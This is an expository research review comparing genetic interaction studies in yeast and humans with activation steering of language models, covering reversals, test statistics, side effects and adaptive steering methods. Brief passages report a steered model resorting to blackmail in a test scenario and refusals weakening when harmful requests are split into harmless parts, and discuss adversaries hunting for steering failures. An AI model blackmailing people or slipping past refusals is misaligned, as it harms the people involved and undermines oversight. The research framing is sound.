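Redundancy is especially easy to miss in a population. Hill and colleagues include a model in which the trait stays normal as long as a person has the working version of at least one of several genes. With two genes at a frequency of 50%, the additive share is 27%, and with 100 genes it is practically zero. But with 100 genes, almost everyone has at least one working version, so there is almost no variation to explain. An experimenter who disabled all the genes would find a large effect that a population survey would miss.

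### Rare and common variants in the same person

The mathematics explains why additive models could work even if interactions were everywhere. It does not show that interactions are large in people, and several studies suggest that many are not. A good way to look for large interactions is to study people who carry a rare variant with a large effect, since such a variant might be expected to change how the rest of the genome acts.

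Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci*, looked for such changes in 419,854 British volunteers. About 12% carried a rare and probably damaging variant in a part of the genome where such variants can cause developmental disorders. Carrying one lowered results on a reasoning test about as much as a drop of 20 percentile points on a polygenic score for education, which sums the effects of many common variants. The reduction was similar at every level of the polygenic score. People in the top fifth of the polygenic score did about one point better on the 13-point test than people in the bottom fifth, whether or not they carried a rare variant.

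Gusev calls results like this "genuinely surprising", and they are strong evidence that large and small genetic effects can simply add up. The main weakness is that people with severe disorders rarely volunteer for such studies, so the sample may leave out those in whom a rare variant overwhelmed every other influence.

In *Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions*, Fahed, Wang and colleagues (2020) did something similar for diseases. Each standard deviation of the polygenic score multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.44 in carriers of a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant and by 1.57 in other women, but the difference was not significant. For heart disease, the factors were 2.31 in carriers of a variant that raises cholesterol and 1.74 in others. This difference was not significant either, but only 56 people carried the cholesterol variant,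 and the true factor for them could plausibly be anywhere from 1.16 to 4.57.

These effects add up on a logarithmic scale, but a patient needs a probability. By age 75, the estimated risk of breast cancer rises from 3.3% at the lowest polygenic scores to 29.6% at the highest in women without a harmful variant, and from 12.7% to 75.7% in carriers. The same variant therefore adds 9 percentage points of risk at the lowest scores and 46 at the highest, with no detectable interaction in the statistical model. *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases* (Heyne, Ludwig and Schmidt, 2026) reports that common variants modify the effects of rare ones across a broad range of conditions.

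A larger search does find some variants whose effects depend on the rest of the genome. In *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis*, Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) tested 15,601 variants already associated with one of 53 traits, in about 300,000 people. They tested whether all of a variant's interactions together explained any of the variation in the trait, rather than testing pairs of variants. They found 16 clear cases, and all five that they could check in an American data set replicated. Their test reliably detects interactions that explain at least 0.5% of the variation in a trait, so it could have missed many weaker ones.

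In those 16 cases, the interactions explained more variation than the variant's average effect did, by a factor of about 12 on average and about 7 in the median case. In Fu and colleagues' model, a ratio of 7 means that the standard deviation of the effect across people is about 2.6 times its mean. If the effects follow a bell curve, the variant works in the opposite direction in roughly 35% of people. These are the most extreme of 15,601 variants, so selecting them probably inflated the estimates somewhat. But all 16 had passed the ordinary test for an average effect, which did not distinguish them from variants that have the same effect in everyone.

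### Choosing an intervention for one individual

Gusev simulated individuals to test how useful average effects are for changing a trait. The goal was to bring each individual's trait value below the population mean, as a doctor might want to do with cholesterol. At each step, the simulation removed whichever of the individual's variants raised the trait most on average.

When the interacting variants were all uncommon, average effects captured little of their influence, and removing variants based on those effects often failed. Some removals that should have lowered the trait raised it, and a few individuals ran out of variants to remove. Removing the pair of variants with the largest trait-raising interaction steadily lowered the trait in every individual. When the variants covered the full range of frequencies, both strategies mostly worked.

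The simulation is an extreme case, because its variants act only through interactions. Removing pairs also requires knowing the true interactions, and nobody knows them for a real trait. Average effects capture most of what common variants do, so interventions on common variants should usually change the trait in the intended direction. Whether this holds for rare variants is unknown, because few people carry any two of them together, so even very large studies have little power to detect their interactions.

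An intervention can also have no effect, rather than the opposite of the intended one. Gusev describes a model in which the weakest of several pathways determines a trait. If a person's pathways have levels of 3, 5 and 6, raising the second from 5 to 8 changes nothing, while raising the first from 3 to 5 raises the trait by 2. A treatment aimed at the pathway that is most often the weakest will do nothing for people whose weakest pathway is a different one. *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis in Complex Traits* finds such models useful but concludes that additive variance is probably still much more important than the rest. Additive variance can be the most important part of the variation in a population even if a treatment's effect on one person depends on which of their pathways is weakest.

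### A smooth average with reversals inside it

Suppose a steering vector at strength 1 shifts the log-odds of the wanted answer by +2 on 70% of inputs and by −1 on the other 30%. The mean shift is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = +1.1

If the shifts grow in proportion to the steering strength, the mean rises in a straight line and does not show the reversals. Averaging probabilities also hides them. The table shows the probability of the wanted answer if every input starts at 50%.

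| Strength | On 70% of inputs | On 30% of inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Raising the strength from 1 to 3 makes the wanted answer almost certain on most inputs and nearly eliminates it on the rest. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this and probably conclude that the vector works and that its effect levels off after strength 1.

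*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* shows this in a real vector, tested on questions about gun rights. The average curve rises smoothly, but the individual curves show that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of the questions, as Tan and colleagues found for many other behaviours. The same note describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for completing sentences with the right name, but mattered only in sentences that mentioned the two names in one particular order. Mixing inputs on which a hypothesis is true with inputs on which it is false can produce such a result, as long as the first group is large enough to dominate the average.

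Error bars on the mean do not show how much the effect varies between inputs. With 300 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean in the example is narrow, from about 0.94 to 1.26, but the standard deviation across inputs is 1.4, larger than the mean. A second vector that shifted every input by exactly 1.1 would have the same mean and no reversals, so it would be far better for control.

A useful report would therefore give the mean, the standard deviation, the share of inputs with a reversal and the size of the worst reversals, along with some of the worst inputs so that readers can look for a pattern. The share of reversals should count only negative shifts beyond a threshold, because a shift of −0.01, unlike one of −3, is unlikely to change an answer. When the output is randomly sampled free text, researchers also need several replies per prompt both with and without steering. Otherwise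 they will mistake random differences between replies for differences between prompts.

The mean also depends on the mix of inputs, just as a variant's average effect depends on the frequencies of other variants. A published average effect therefore describes the vector on a particular test set. For example, if 30% of inputs shift by +2 and 70% by −1, the same vector has a mean effect of −0.1.

Finding the cause of the spread is harder than reporting it. In a discussion below the note, its author recommends reporting the variance with the mean and, if there is already reason to suspect an irrelevant factor, measuring how much of the variance it explains. They warn against trying one explanation after another, or removing inputs until the variance looks small, because either can produce a tidy result by chance.

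### What 300 successes show

A developer might test a vector on 300 randomly chosen inputs and find no reversals. If the true reversal rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when r is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n tests find no reversals, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

A rate of 1% still allows 10,000 reversals in a million uses. That may be acceptable if the result is summaries in a slightly wrong tone, but not if it is dangerous answers that the vector should prevent. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. If the effect reverses on one input in 10,000, a test on 300 inputs will miss the problem 97% of the time.

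Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the exact calculation at the same level of confidence. Subbiah and colleagues used five randomly chosen questions at each setting to pick the layer and strength for each of their 36 style vectors. That is reasonable for a first search, and they later tested the vectors on 225 writing tasks, but the choice of setting rests on very little evidence about single inputs.

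The bound also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a vector's effect never reverses on 99% of inputs but reverses half the time on the other 1%, which are questions in a language the developer did not consider. The overall reversal rate is 0.5%, and a test on 300 inputs has a 22% chance of finding no reversals. If that language later makes up a fifth of all use, the rate rises to 10%, even though neither the model nor the vector has changed.

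Subbiah and colleagues observed a large change of this kind. They made their vectors from replies to short everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and used them while the models summarized documents or wrote emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. In both models, writing in the second person and adding headers carried over badly. The style of a tweet, however, became stronger. They suggest that the vectors may partly capture how a trait appears in one task. It may also be less natural for a model to put a personal style into a summary, in which case a better vector would not fully solve the problem.

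A low average rate of reversals offers little protection against an adversary, who may need only one and doesn't have to draw inputs at random. If one input in 1,000 causes a reversal, an attacker who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A skilled attacker will look where reversals are likely, for instance among prompts on which the unsteered model already leans the wrong way. The relevant evidence is how much effort people needed to break the steering when they tried, and testing 300 random inputs doesn't provide it.

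### Choosing varied contexts

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred questions that a language model wrote from one instruction may be so similar that they count as far fewer independent tests. Similarly, testing a mutation in 300 mice of one strain measures its effect in that strain very precisely but gives almost no information about its effect in other strains.

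Suppose the effect of an intervention varies between contexts with variance B and between inputs within a context with variance W. If a researcher tests n inputs in each of K contexts, the variance of the estimated mean is

B/K + W/(Kn)

Increasing n reduces only the second term. If B = W = 1 and there are 300 tests in total, the standard error is 1.0 with all 300 in one context and 0.19 with ten in each of 30 contexts. The second design measures the average across contexts five times as precisely and also shows how much the contexts differ.

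The experiment with mice from 30 strains follows the same logic, with a control for each strain. Steering likewise needs a control for each context, which means also running every prompt with the strength at zero. This takes little compute.

For a language model, the contexts should differ in ways that plausibly change the effect, such as subject, language, answer format, system prompt and length of conversation. The panel should also include inputs on which the unsteered model does the opposite of what the developer wants. Sampling prompts in proportion to ordinary use would estimate the average effect well but might include hardly any of these inputs. A developer can include them and still estimate the average by testing a fixed number of inputs in every context, reporting each context separately, and then weighting the results by expected use.

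Even if a vector works in all 30 contexts of a varied panel, it could still fail in almost 10% of similar contexts, by the same calculation as before. The calculation gives no bound for contexts of a different kind. The same limitation applies to the 169 yeast genotypes, which all came from a single cross.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A vector that reliably changes the intended behaviour may also change others. To first order, adding αv changes any measured behaviour f by α∇f·v. This is zero only if f has no slope in the direction of v, which would be a coincidence for most behaviours, so the practical question is how large the side effects are.

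Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) report an example with a threshold in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*. Damage to FLG, the gene for a protein in the skin barrier, was associated with changed levels of 41 of the 2,906 blood proteins they measured. Having both copies damaged was also associated with poorer lung function, but people with one damaged copy had lung function statistically indistinguishable from that of people with none. Side effects of steering could have thresholds too, so developers should check for them at every strength they intend to use, even if they find none at half strength.

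The most familiar side effect of steering is worse text. For some traits, Subbiah and colleagues found no setting that gave both a clear style and coherent text. Of the two models, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the trait. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diallo and colleagues in which 190 people rated text steered towards various emotions. The readers noticed the emotions, but beyond a certain steering strength the text became harder and harder to understand.

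Steering can harm more than coherence. A fluent summary in the intended tone can still contain a false statement, which a test of style and coherence would probably miss. *Behavioral Couplings* found that untargeted behaviours can appear even when the vectors for the two behaviours do not overlap. A report on a vector should therefore cover factual accuracy, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and any other behaviour that matters for the intended use, each measured with and without steering. As a control, adding a random vector of the same length would show whether a side effect comes from this particular direction or from any disturbance to the model.

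Averages can hide side effects as well as reversals. If steering makes a model refuse 5% more of the harmful requests and 5% more of the harmless ones, an average over both looks like a small gain in caution, even though half of the change comes from refusing harmless requests. Testing many behaviours also weakens each conclusion. A developer who sees no failures in 300 tests of one behaviour can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. To be 95% confident about 20 such behaviours at once, the developer would have to raise that bound to about 2%.

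### How practitioners check a change

Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use steering to correct mistakes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The participants could see which sparse autoencoder features had contributed most to a wrong answer and could turn each one down to zero or up to twice its value. In one task, words written on an image misled the model. In the other, the model assigned women to lower-status jobs.

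All eight participants corrected both mistakes, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Seven turned down features that looked suspicious, and only two tried turning up features for the right answer. One participant fixed the first mistake on the fourth attempt without having recognised either the problem or the feature responsible, so correcting an answer does not prove that someone understood what was wrong.

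Six participants said they trusted an explanation because they had seen the model respond when they changed the feature. This is a good reason to believe that the feature affects the image on the screen, but a much weaker reason to leave it switched off for other images. Several participants raised this concern themselves. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three pointed out that a correction that works on single cases may not generalise. The only participant with previous experience of steering wanted a direction to work across different data sets. Another asked for results on a full test set, and a third would not rely on the method in medicine without evidence of robustness.

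One participant proposed showing a global score next to the corrected answer, so that users could decide whether fixing one case is worth the effect on everything else. This would be fairly easy to build, since the program could rerun a fixed set of images after every change. The display should show how many answers got better and how many got worse, because a single score would stay the same if a change corrected 50 answers and broke 50 others.

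The interviews are better evidence about what people do when they first try steering than about professional practice. Seven of the eight participants had never used it before, only one correctly understood what the slider did to a feature, and Labarta and colleagues chose mistakes whose causes were easy to see. The researchers knew of only two earlier studies that had measured how steering works for the people who use it or read its results. In one demonstration of their tool, a medical version of CLIP misclassified a picture of a melanoma with the word "regular" written across it. Turning off a feature that responds to text restored the right diagnosis. More checks are needed because the demonstration does not show what the same change would do to a picture in which the writing is a scale or a label that the model needs.

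## Predicting and correcting for context

Testing a vector on varied inputs shows how often it fails. To prevent those failures, a researcher must predict an intervention's effect in a new case or use an intervention that adjusts to the case. Geneticists can explain part of the variation in a perturbation's effect, but seldom enough to predict the effect in a single strain. Researchers can predict fairly well which behaviours will respond to steering, but less well what steering will do on a single prompt. Several new methods that adjust the steering to the input raise average scores, but each adds a component that can fail.

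### Four hubs in the yeast genome

Hale and colleagues treated the variation in a guide's effect as a trait they could map. They subtracted the guide's average effect across all genotypes from its effect in each one, then searched for loci where the version a cell had inherited predicted the difference. They found 234 interacting loci, with at least one for 202 of the 460 genes whose silencing had variable effects. Four regions of the genome, which they call hubs, contained 157 of these loci. The largest hub, on chromosome XIII, modified the effects of silencing 76 genes, and the smallest, on chromosome XIV, modified 18.

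On chromosomes VII and XIV, normal cells grow about equally well with either parent's version of the hub, so studying only unperturbed cells would give no reason to suspect these hubs. When a guide silences an interacting gene, one version becomes an advantage, and the advantage grows with the harm the guide does. On chromosomes X and XIII, one version helps normal cells grow, and silencing an interacting gene usually shrinks this benefit. On chromosome XIII, it sometimes turns the benefit into a disadvantage.

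The hubs on chromosomes X and XIII help explain a wider finding, that harmful mutations often hurt fitter strains more. If one version of a hub adds 0.10 to a cell's growth normally but only 0.04 when a certain gene is silent, cells with this version start out fitter and lose 0.06 more from the silencing than cells with the other version. Earlier work with transposon insertions in yeast found the same pattern, and two of the four hubs overlap regions that modified the effects of many insertions. The product rule for yeast growth also predicts larger losses in fitter strains.

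Measurement error can also create the pattern. An experiment that overestimates a strain's normal growth will also overestimate how much a mutation harms it. This is a small concern here because most of the thousands of guides in each genotype had no clear effect, and so provided many measurements of its normal growth.

The pattern is real but of little use for prediction. Normal growth explained 14.9% of the variance in the remainders (R² = 0.149), which reduces the typical prediction error by only 8%. Normal growth could not have captured the hubs on VII and XIV, because they hardly affect it. More harmful guides also tended to have more variable effects, and this relationship was stronger (R² = 0.543), partly because of noise.

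Knowing every genetic variant a cell carries would help more, but adding up their separate effects would not be enough. Genetic differences explained on average 74% of the variance in the remainders, while additive effects explained only 36%. Hale and colleagues attribute the rest of the genetic contribution, about half, to loci that act in combination. A sample of 169 genotypes is too small to map many of these combinations.

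Researchers could search for hubs in steering in the same way. They would apply many vectors to the same prompts, subtract each vector's average effect, and look for properties of the prompt that predict the remainder for many vectors. One likely hub is the letter of the wanted answer, which altered the effects of many vectors in Tan and colleagues' work.

### Deep networks against simple addition

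In a 2025 test, several deep networks, some pretrained on millions of cells, all predicted the effects of paired gene changes less accurately than a rule that added the effects of the two separate changes. The data came from an experiment that had increased the activity of one or two genes at a time in human cells, and the networks had to predict the activity of 1,000 other genes after a new pair of changes. The additive rule cannot predict interactions, but the networks were no better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the cells had not changed. With enough data, a deep network might learn the combinations that additive models miss.

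Addition predicts well when most pairs interact weakly, so a low average error does not show that a method can find the rare strong interactions. The failure to find interactions is therefore the more damaging result. In a related test on changes to single genes, a linear model predicted better when first trained on perturbations in another cell type. It predicted best for genes about equally active in both types. Newer networks may do better, but these results favour measuring the same interventions in a similar background over training on large amounts of unperturbed data.

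### Which behaviours will steer

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each of the activation differences averaged to make it. If all the differences point the same way, the agreement is 1. If 250 differences of equal length are all at right angles to each other, the agreement is only 0.06, and their average is a poor match for any of them.

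The other property is separation along the vector. Braun projected the activations for the two kinds of answer onto the line of the steering vector and compared the distance between their means with their spread:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold halfway between their means misclassifies 31% of activations when d′ is 1 and 2% when d′ is 4.

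Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, higher agreement and higher separation were each correlated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. But even in the six behaviours that steered best, 10 to 23% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the training prompts, and about half were in the six that steered worst.

Agreement among the differences is informative only when comparing behaviours with the same kind of training prompt. Braun could raise agreement by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, but the resulting vectors steered no better. The instruction probably adds a similar component to every difference, which makes the differences agree without making their average more useful. A behaviour can also steer badly even when some other direction separates the two kinds of answer. In one such case, a standard classifier found a direction that separated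 them completely, although they overlapped along the steering vector.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a measure called linear accessibility, which is based on the model's own output. A language model's last step normalises the final state and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits. Billa applied this step to the state at each earlier layer. A concept's linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts where the right answer has the highest of these early logits. If the output matrix can already decode the concept from the state at a layer, a vector added there has a good chance of raising the intended token's logit.

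In Gemma 2 2B, Billa steered five kinds of completion, such as sums and opposites, at every layer. Within each kind, a layer's accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering there. Accessibility and steering effect both tend to rise towards the end of the network, and controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51. Billa also compared 24 concepts that shared a two-answer format. In each of five models, a concept's highest accessibility had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect.

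Concepts that score near zero on both measures contribute to these high correlations. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The shared format also matters. Across the five original kinds of completion, which differ in format, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

Some individual predictions also failed. Accessibility for one gender concept reached 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that explanation is not very convincing because the probability still had plenty of room to rise. For geography, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility had 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

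The measure takes little compute and can transfer between models, since accessibility in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.85. But Billa tested it almost entirely on answers of one token, and accessibility for those answers was zero in roughly the first 70% of layers, whereas vectors for sycophancy and refusal work near the middle of the network. Linear accessibility is therefore better evidence about whether a vector can promote a particular next word than about whether it can change a general behaviour.

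Agreement, separation and accessibility are averages over many prompts, so they can predict how well steering works for a behaviour as a whole, but not the inputs on which a vector's effect will reverse. Those inputs also vary between vectors. When Braun made several vectors for one behaviour from different training prompts, inputs that responded well to one vector sometimes responded badly to another.

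### What will happen on one prompt

Two features with nearly the same description can have different effects on the same prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. When a model was asked "What is the color of grass?", two features were active on the same word, and both appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

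They found the difference by listing the later features that each one feeds, ranked by the strength of the connection, weighted by how often the two connected features are active together in ordinary text. The feature that mattered led to features for naming colours, including one for the word "green". The other led mostly to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

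To test the idea further, they put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to change the answer, and the researchers scored the correct feature's rank from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

| Information about each feature | Average place |
|---|---|
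| texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| those texts and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. In a group of four, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average place of 2.4 to 2.1. The gain is small and comes from only ten prompts, so the method is far from a reliable forecast, but it can still help narrow a search. Among several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model use blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers turned it up.

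The list of later features comes from averages over many texts, so it is the same for every prompt. The prediction becomes specific to an input when someone compares the list with the prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model write a few tokens under steering and predicts the outcome from what it does on that input.

They produced 1.4 million steered replies from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many steering strengths. A language model labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). For the prediction, they had the steered model write up to six tokens and ran the same tokens through the model without steering, so any difference between the internal states came from the vector. A set of decision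 trees predicted the label from the size and direction of these differences.

For vectors made from average differences, the predictor's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and counts the three outcomes equally. The predictor correctly identified 87 to 93% of over-steered replies, but misclassified 20 to 37% of successful replies as under-steered. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction the state had moved mattered more than the distance.

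This is the best evidence that the outcome on a single input is predictable. Fan and colleagues used the predictor to try the most promising strengths first for each prompt. They found a successful strength almost as often (98%) as by trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. However, the search still needs another model to judge the finished replies. The labels also don't distinguish replies where the vector had no effect from replies where it had the opposite of the intended effect, and someone who relies on steering for safety needs to know which happened.

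### Varying only the strength

A simple way to adjust steering is to keep the direction and let the strength depend on the state. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, call their version CLAS. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) describes the adjustment as a learned gate at each layer, which amounts to

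h + (w·h + b)d

where d is the fixed direction and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The training examples are prompts with completions that show the wanted behaviour, and the gate learns to make those completions more probable.

Hsu and colleagues report that CLAS consistently outperformed a fixed strength across many benchmarks and models. With little labelled data, it matched or beat two common fine-tuning methods. The direction stays the same, so researchers can still study what it represents.

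A gate of this form can become negative, so in principle it could correct an anti-steerable input by reversing the steering vector. This works only if a weighted sum of the activations separates the inputs that need a negative strength from the rest. If the gate misclassifies an input, it may reverse a vector that would have worked. No choice of strength is enough when the right direction itself differs between inputs.

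### Choosing a vector by cluster

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, keep several directions for one behaviour and choose among them while the model runs. They work on the outputs of attention heads, selecting those where a simple classifier best separates good examples from bad ones. For each head, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the activations from good examples into a few clusters, usually two to six, and those from bad examples into the same number.
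2. Pair each bad cluster with a good one, so that the directions from bad to good are as nearly parallel as possible.
3. At each new token, add the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster. Another version adds the direction that changes the current activation's own direction least.

Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model could score perfectly on truth by declining to answer, so they multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The last column is for the version that changes the activation's direction least.

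| Model | No steering | Fixed vectors in attention heads | Fixed vector in the residual stream | Vector chosen by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

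The average gain over the unsteered model was 34.2% for this version, which chooses by cluster, 16.2% for fixed vectors in the heads and 10.8% for a fixed vector in the residual stream. Much of the difference is due to Gemma 2 2B, whose low initial score doubled. Without it, the gains are about 20%, 6% and 12%, so choosing by cluster is still the best of the three, but by a smaller margin. A fourth method, which edits the state with projections, did better than all three in Llama 2 and Qwen.

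Some of the improvement came from fewer refusals. Llama 2 declined to answer 37% of the questions without steering, 31% with fixed vectors in the heads and 8% with the vector chosen by cluster. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers come in several types, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction easily pushes the model into refusing. The scores are averages, so they do not show whether the method also reduced the number of answers that steering made worse.

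The method needs no training beyond the clustering, but users must tune the number of clusters, the steering strength and the number of heads. When an automatic rule chose the number of clusters for each head, scores were lower in all six models. Steering an early head also changes the states that later heads receive, so those states may no longer resemble the activations used to form the clusters. Two almost identical activations can get different vectors if they fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary.

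Testing also becomes harder, since each direction can fail separately. If one cluster receives 2% of the inputs, a test on 300 random inputs will include about six from that cluster. Even if all six succeed and the overall result looks excellent, the test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that cluster.

### A learned adapter

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, do not add a vector at all. They train a small change to the four weight matrices that attention uses in each layer, which compute the queries, keys, values and output. Each matrix W becomes

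W + λABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices, so the change has few parameters. The change stays fixed after training, but its effect depends on the input because the model multiplies it by the current activations. If Δq and Δk are the resulting changes in a query and a key, the attention score changes in proportion to

q·Δk + Δq·k + Δq·Δk

Every term depends on the tokens involved, and softmax then adds a further nonlinearity.

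Each training example contains an instruction, a concept, a response that shows the concept and one that does not. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the original model. The researchers train one adapter per model on many concepts together, then use it for concepts that were not in the training data. This saves work for each new concept but requires a large collection of paired responses at the start.

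On AxBench, which tests how well a model follows an instruction while expressing a given concept, the adapter scored 1.55 out of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 1.32 for prompting. Its improvement over prompting ranged from 0.65 points in the smallest Llama model to 0.06 in Qwen3-4B. This comparison does not show how much better the adapter is than a fixed vector. The adapter's main advantage was in expressing the concept. In five of the six models, its score for following the instruction was no higher than with prompting, and it was as much as 0.30 lower in Gemma 2 2B.

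For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues also compared the adapter's average effect on the activations with an ordinary steering vector. Their directions were more similar for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes such as how a text develops an argument. A fixed vector may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the adapter on broad changes. But this similarity does not guarantee that the vector works. Fan and colleagues found that steering worked less often for surface properties, including emojis and bold text, than for styles and personas.

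Unlike a vector, the adapter has no single direction to inspect. It also weakened the models' refusals in some cases when the researchers split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a dangerous concept. A developer who uses the adapter to change a model's tone would therefore have to retest refusals, even if the adapter's training didn't involve them.

### Moving along a curve

For some concepts, the right steering direction depends on the starting state. Language models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle, according to work that Butt and colleagues cite. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday. A fixed vector that moves Monday to Tuesday would therefore push Thursday almost directly away from Friday, a sign reversal that follows from the shape of the representation alone.

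Butt and colleagues' method, KANSteer, learns the curve and moves the state along it. It has two parts. The encoder e converts an activation x into one number, its position on the curve, and the function γ converts a position back into a point in activation space. To steer by α, the method adds

v(x) = γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

Suppose the curve is γ(z) = (z, z²). With α = 1, a state at position 0 moves by (1, 1), while a state at position 1 moves by (1, 3).

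The training images show each concept at five ordered levels, all generated from the same starting noise. The encoder and the curve are trained together to reproduce the difference between the activations at every pair of levels, with a penalty if the positions are in the wrong order. Each coordinate of γ is a smooth function of position, so a researcher can plot how it changes along the curve.

In the fastest of three configurations of the FLUX.1 image generator, the curve left 47% of the variation in the activation differences unexplained, compared with 62% for a straight line. A measure of whether the image changed in the intended direction was 0.170 with the curve and 0.108 with the line. Images steered along the curve also resembled normally prompted images more closely, and they passed through wavy hair before reaching curly hair, while the line tended to jump from one end to the other.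 When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first three levels, it still did better than the line on all five.

These gains are clear, but they come from image generators, where intermediate levels are easy to produce and recognise. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compares curved and straight steering on artificial data whose curvature the researchers can set. The curved method's advantage grew with the curvature. Beyond a certain point, the straight method failed badly because it pushed states far from any that occur naturally, and stronger steering made this worse. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the curved set of activations correspond to differences in the model's output. A step of a given length along the curve should therefore change behaviour by a similar amount wherever it starts,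 which a straight step does not guarantee.

Fitting a curve requires more data than fitting a vector. Butt and colleagues trained on 800 sets of images per concept, each with all five levels. Doing the same for sycophancy would require many texts that differ in their degree of sycophancy and little else, and someone would have to decide how to order the levels. The method also assumes that one number can describe the state's position. If the encoder gets that number wrong, the intervention follows the curve from the wrong place. On the circle of weekdays, mistaking Thursday for Monday would cause the same reversal as a fixed vector.

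## Where the comparison between genes and features fails

From the yeast screens alone, we would expect a steering vector's effect to vary in size from input to input but rarely reverse. That expectation depends on the comparison between genes and features, which fails in several ways. Some differences between the two make steering less dependable than genetics suggests, and others make it more dependable.

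### Adding instead of removing

Unlike a gene knockout, which removes something the cell had, steering usually adds something. It often adds more than the network ever produces on its own, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Steering is therefore closer to overexpression, in which a geneticist makes a cell produce more of a gene's product than it normally would.

A knockout removes a gene completely, so it has one dose and one effect in each strain. Overexpression and steering can be applied at many strengths, and their effects can change direction as the strength increases. For example, a token's probability can rise with steering strength and then fall. The frequency with which a knockout's effect depends on genetic background is therefore a reasonable comparison for ablation but a poor one for strong steering.

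Silencing and activating genes can also lead to different conclusions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological Foundation Models* tested whether attention weights in networks trained on gene activity predict which genes respond when researchers alter another gene. In one human cell line, the weights did about as well as simple correlations between genes when researchers silenced a gene, but worse when they activated one. This is evidence about a prediction method rather than the genes themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that results about removal hold for addition.

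### States that no prompt can reach

A knockout leaves the organism in a state that nature could have produced, because null alleles arise by mutation and some healthy people carry two of them. By contrast, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the same internal state as steering is zero.

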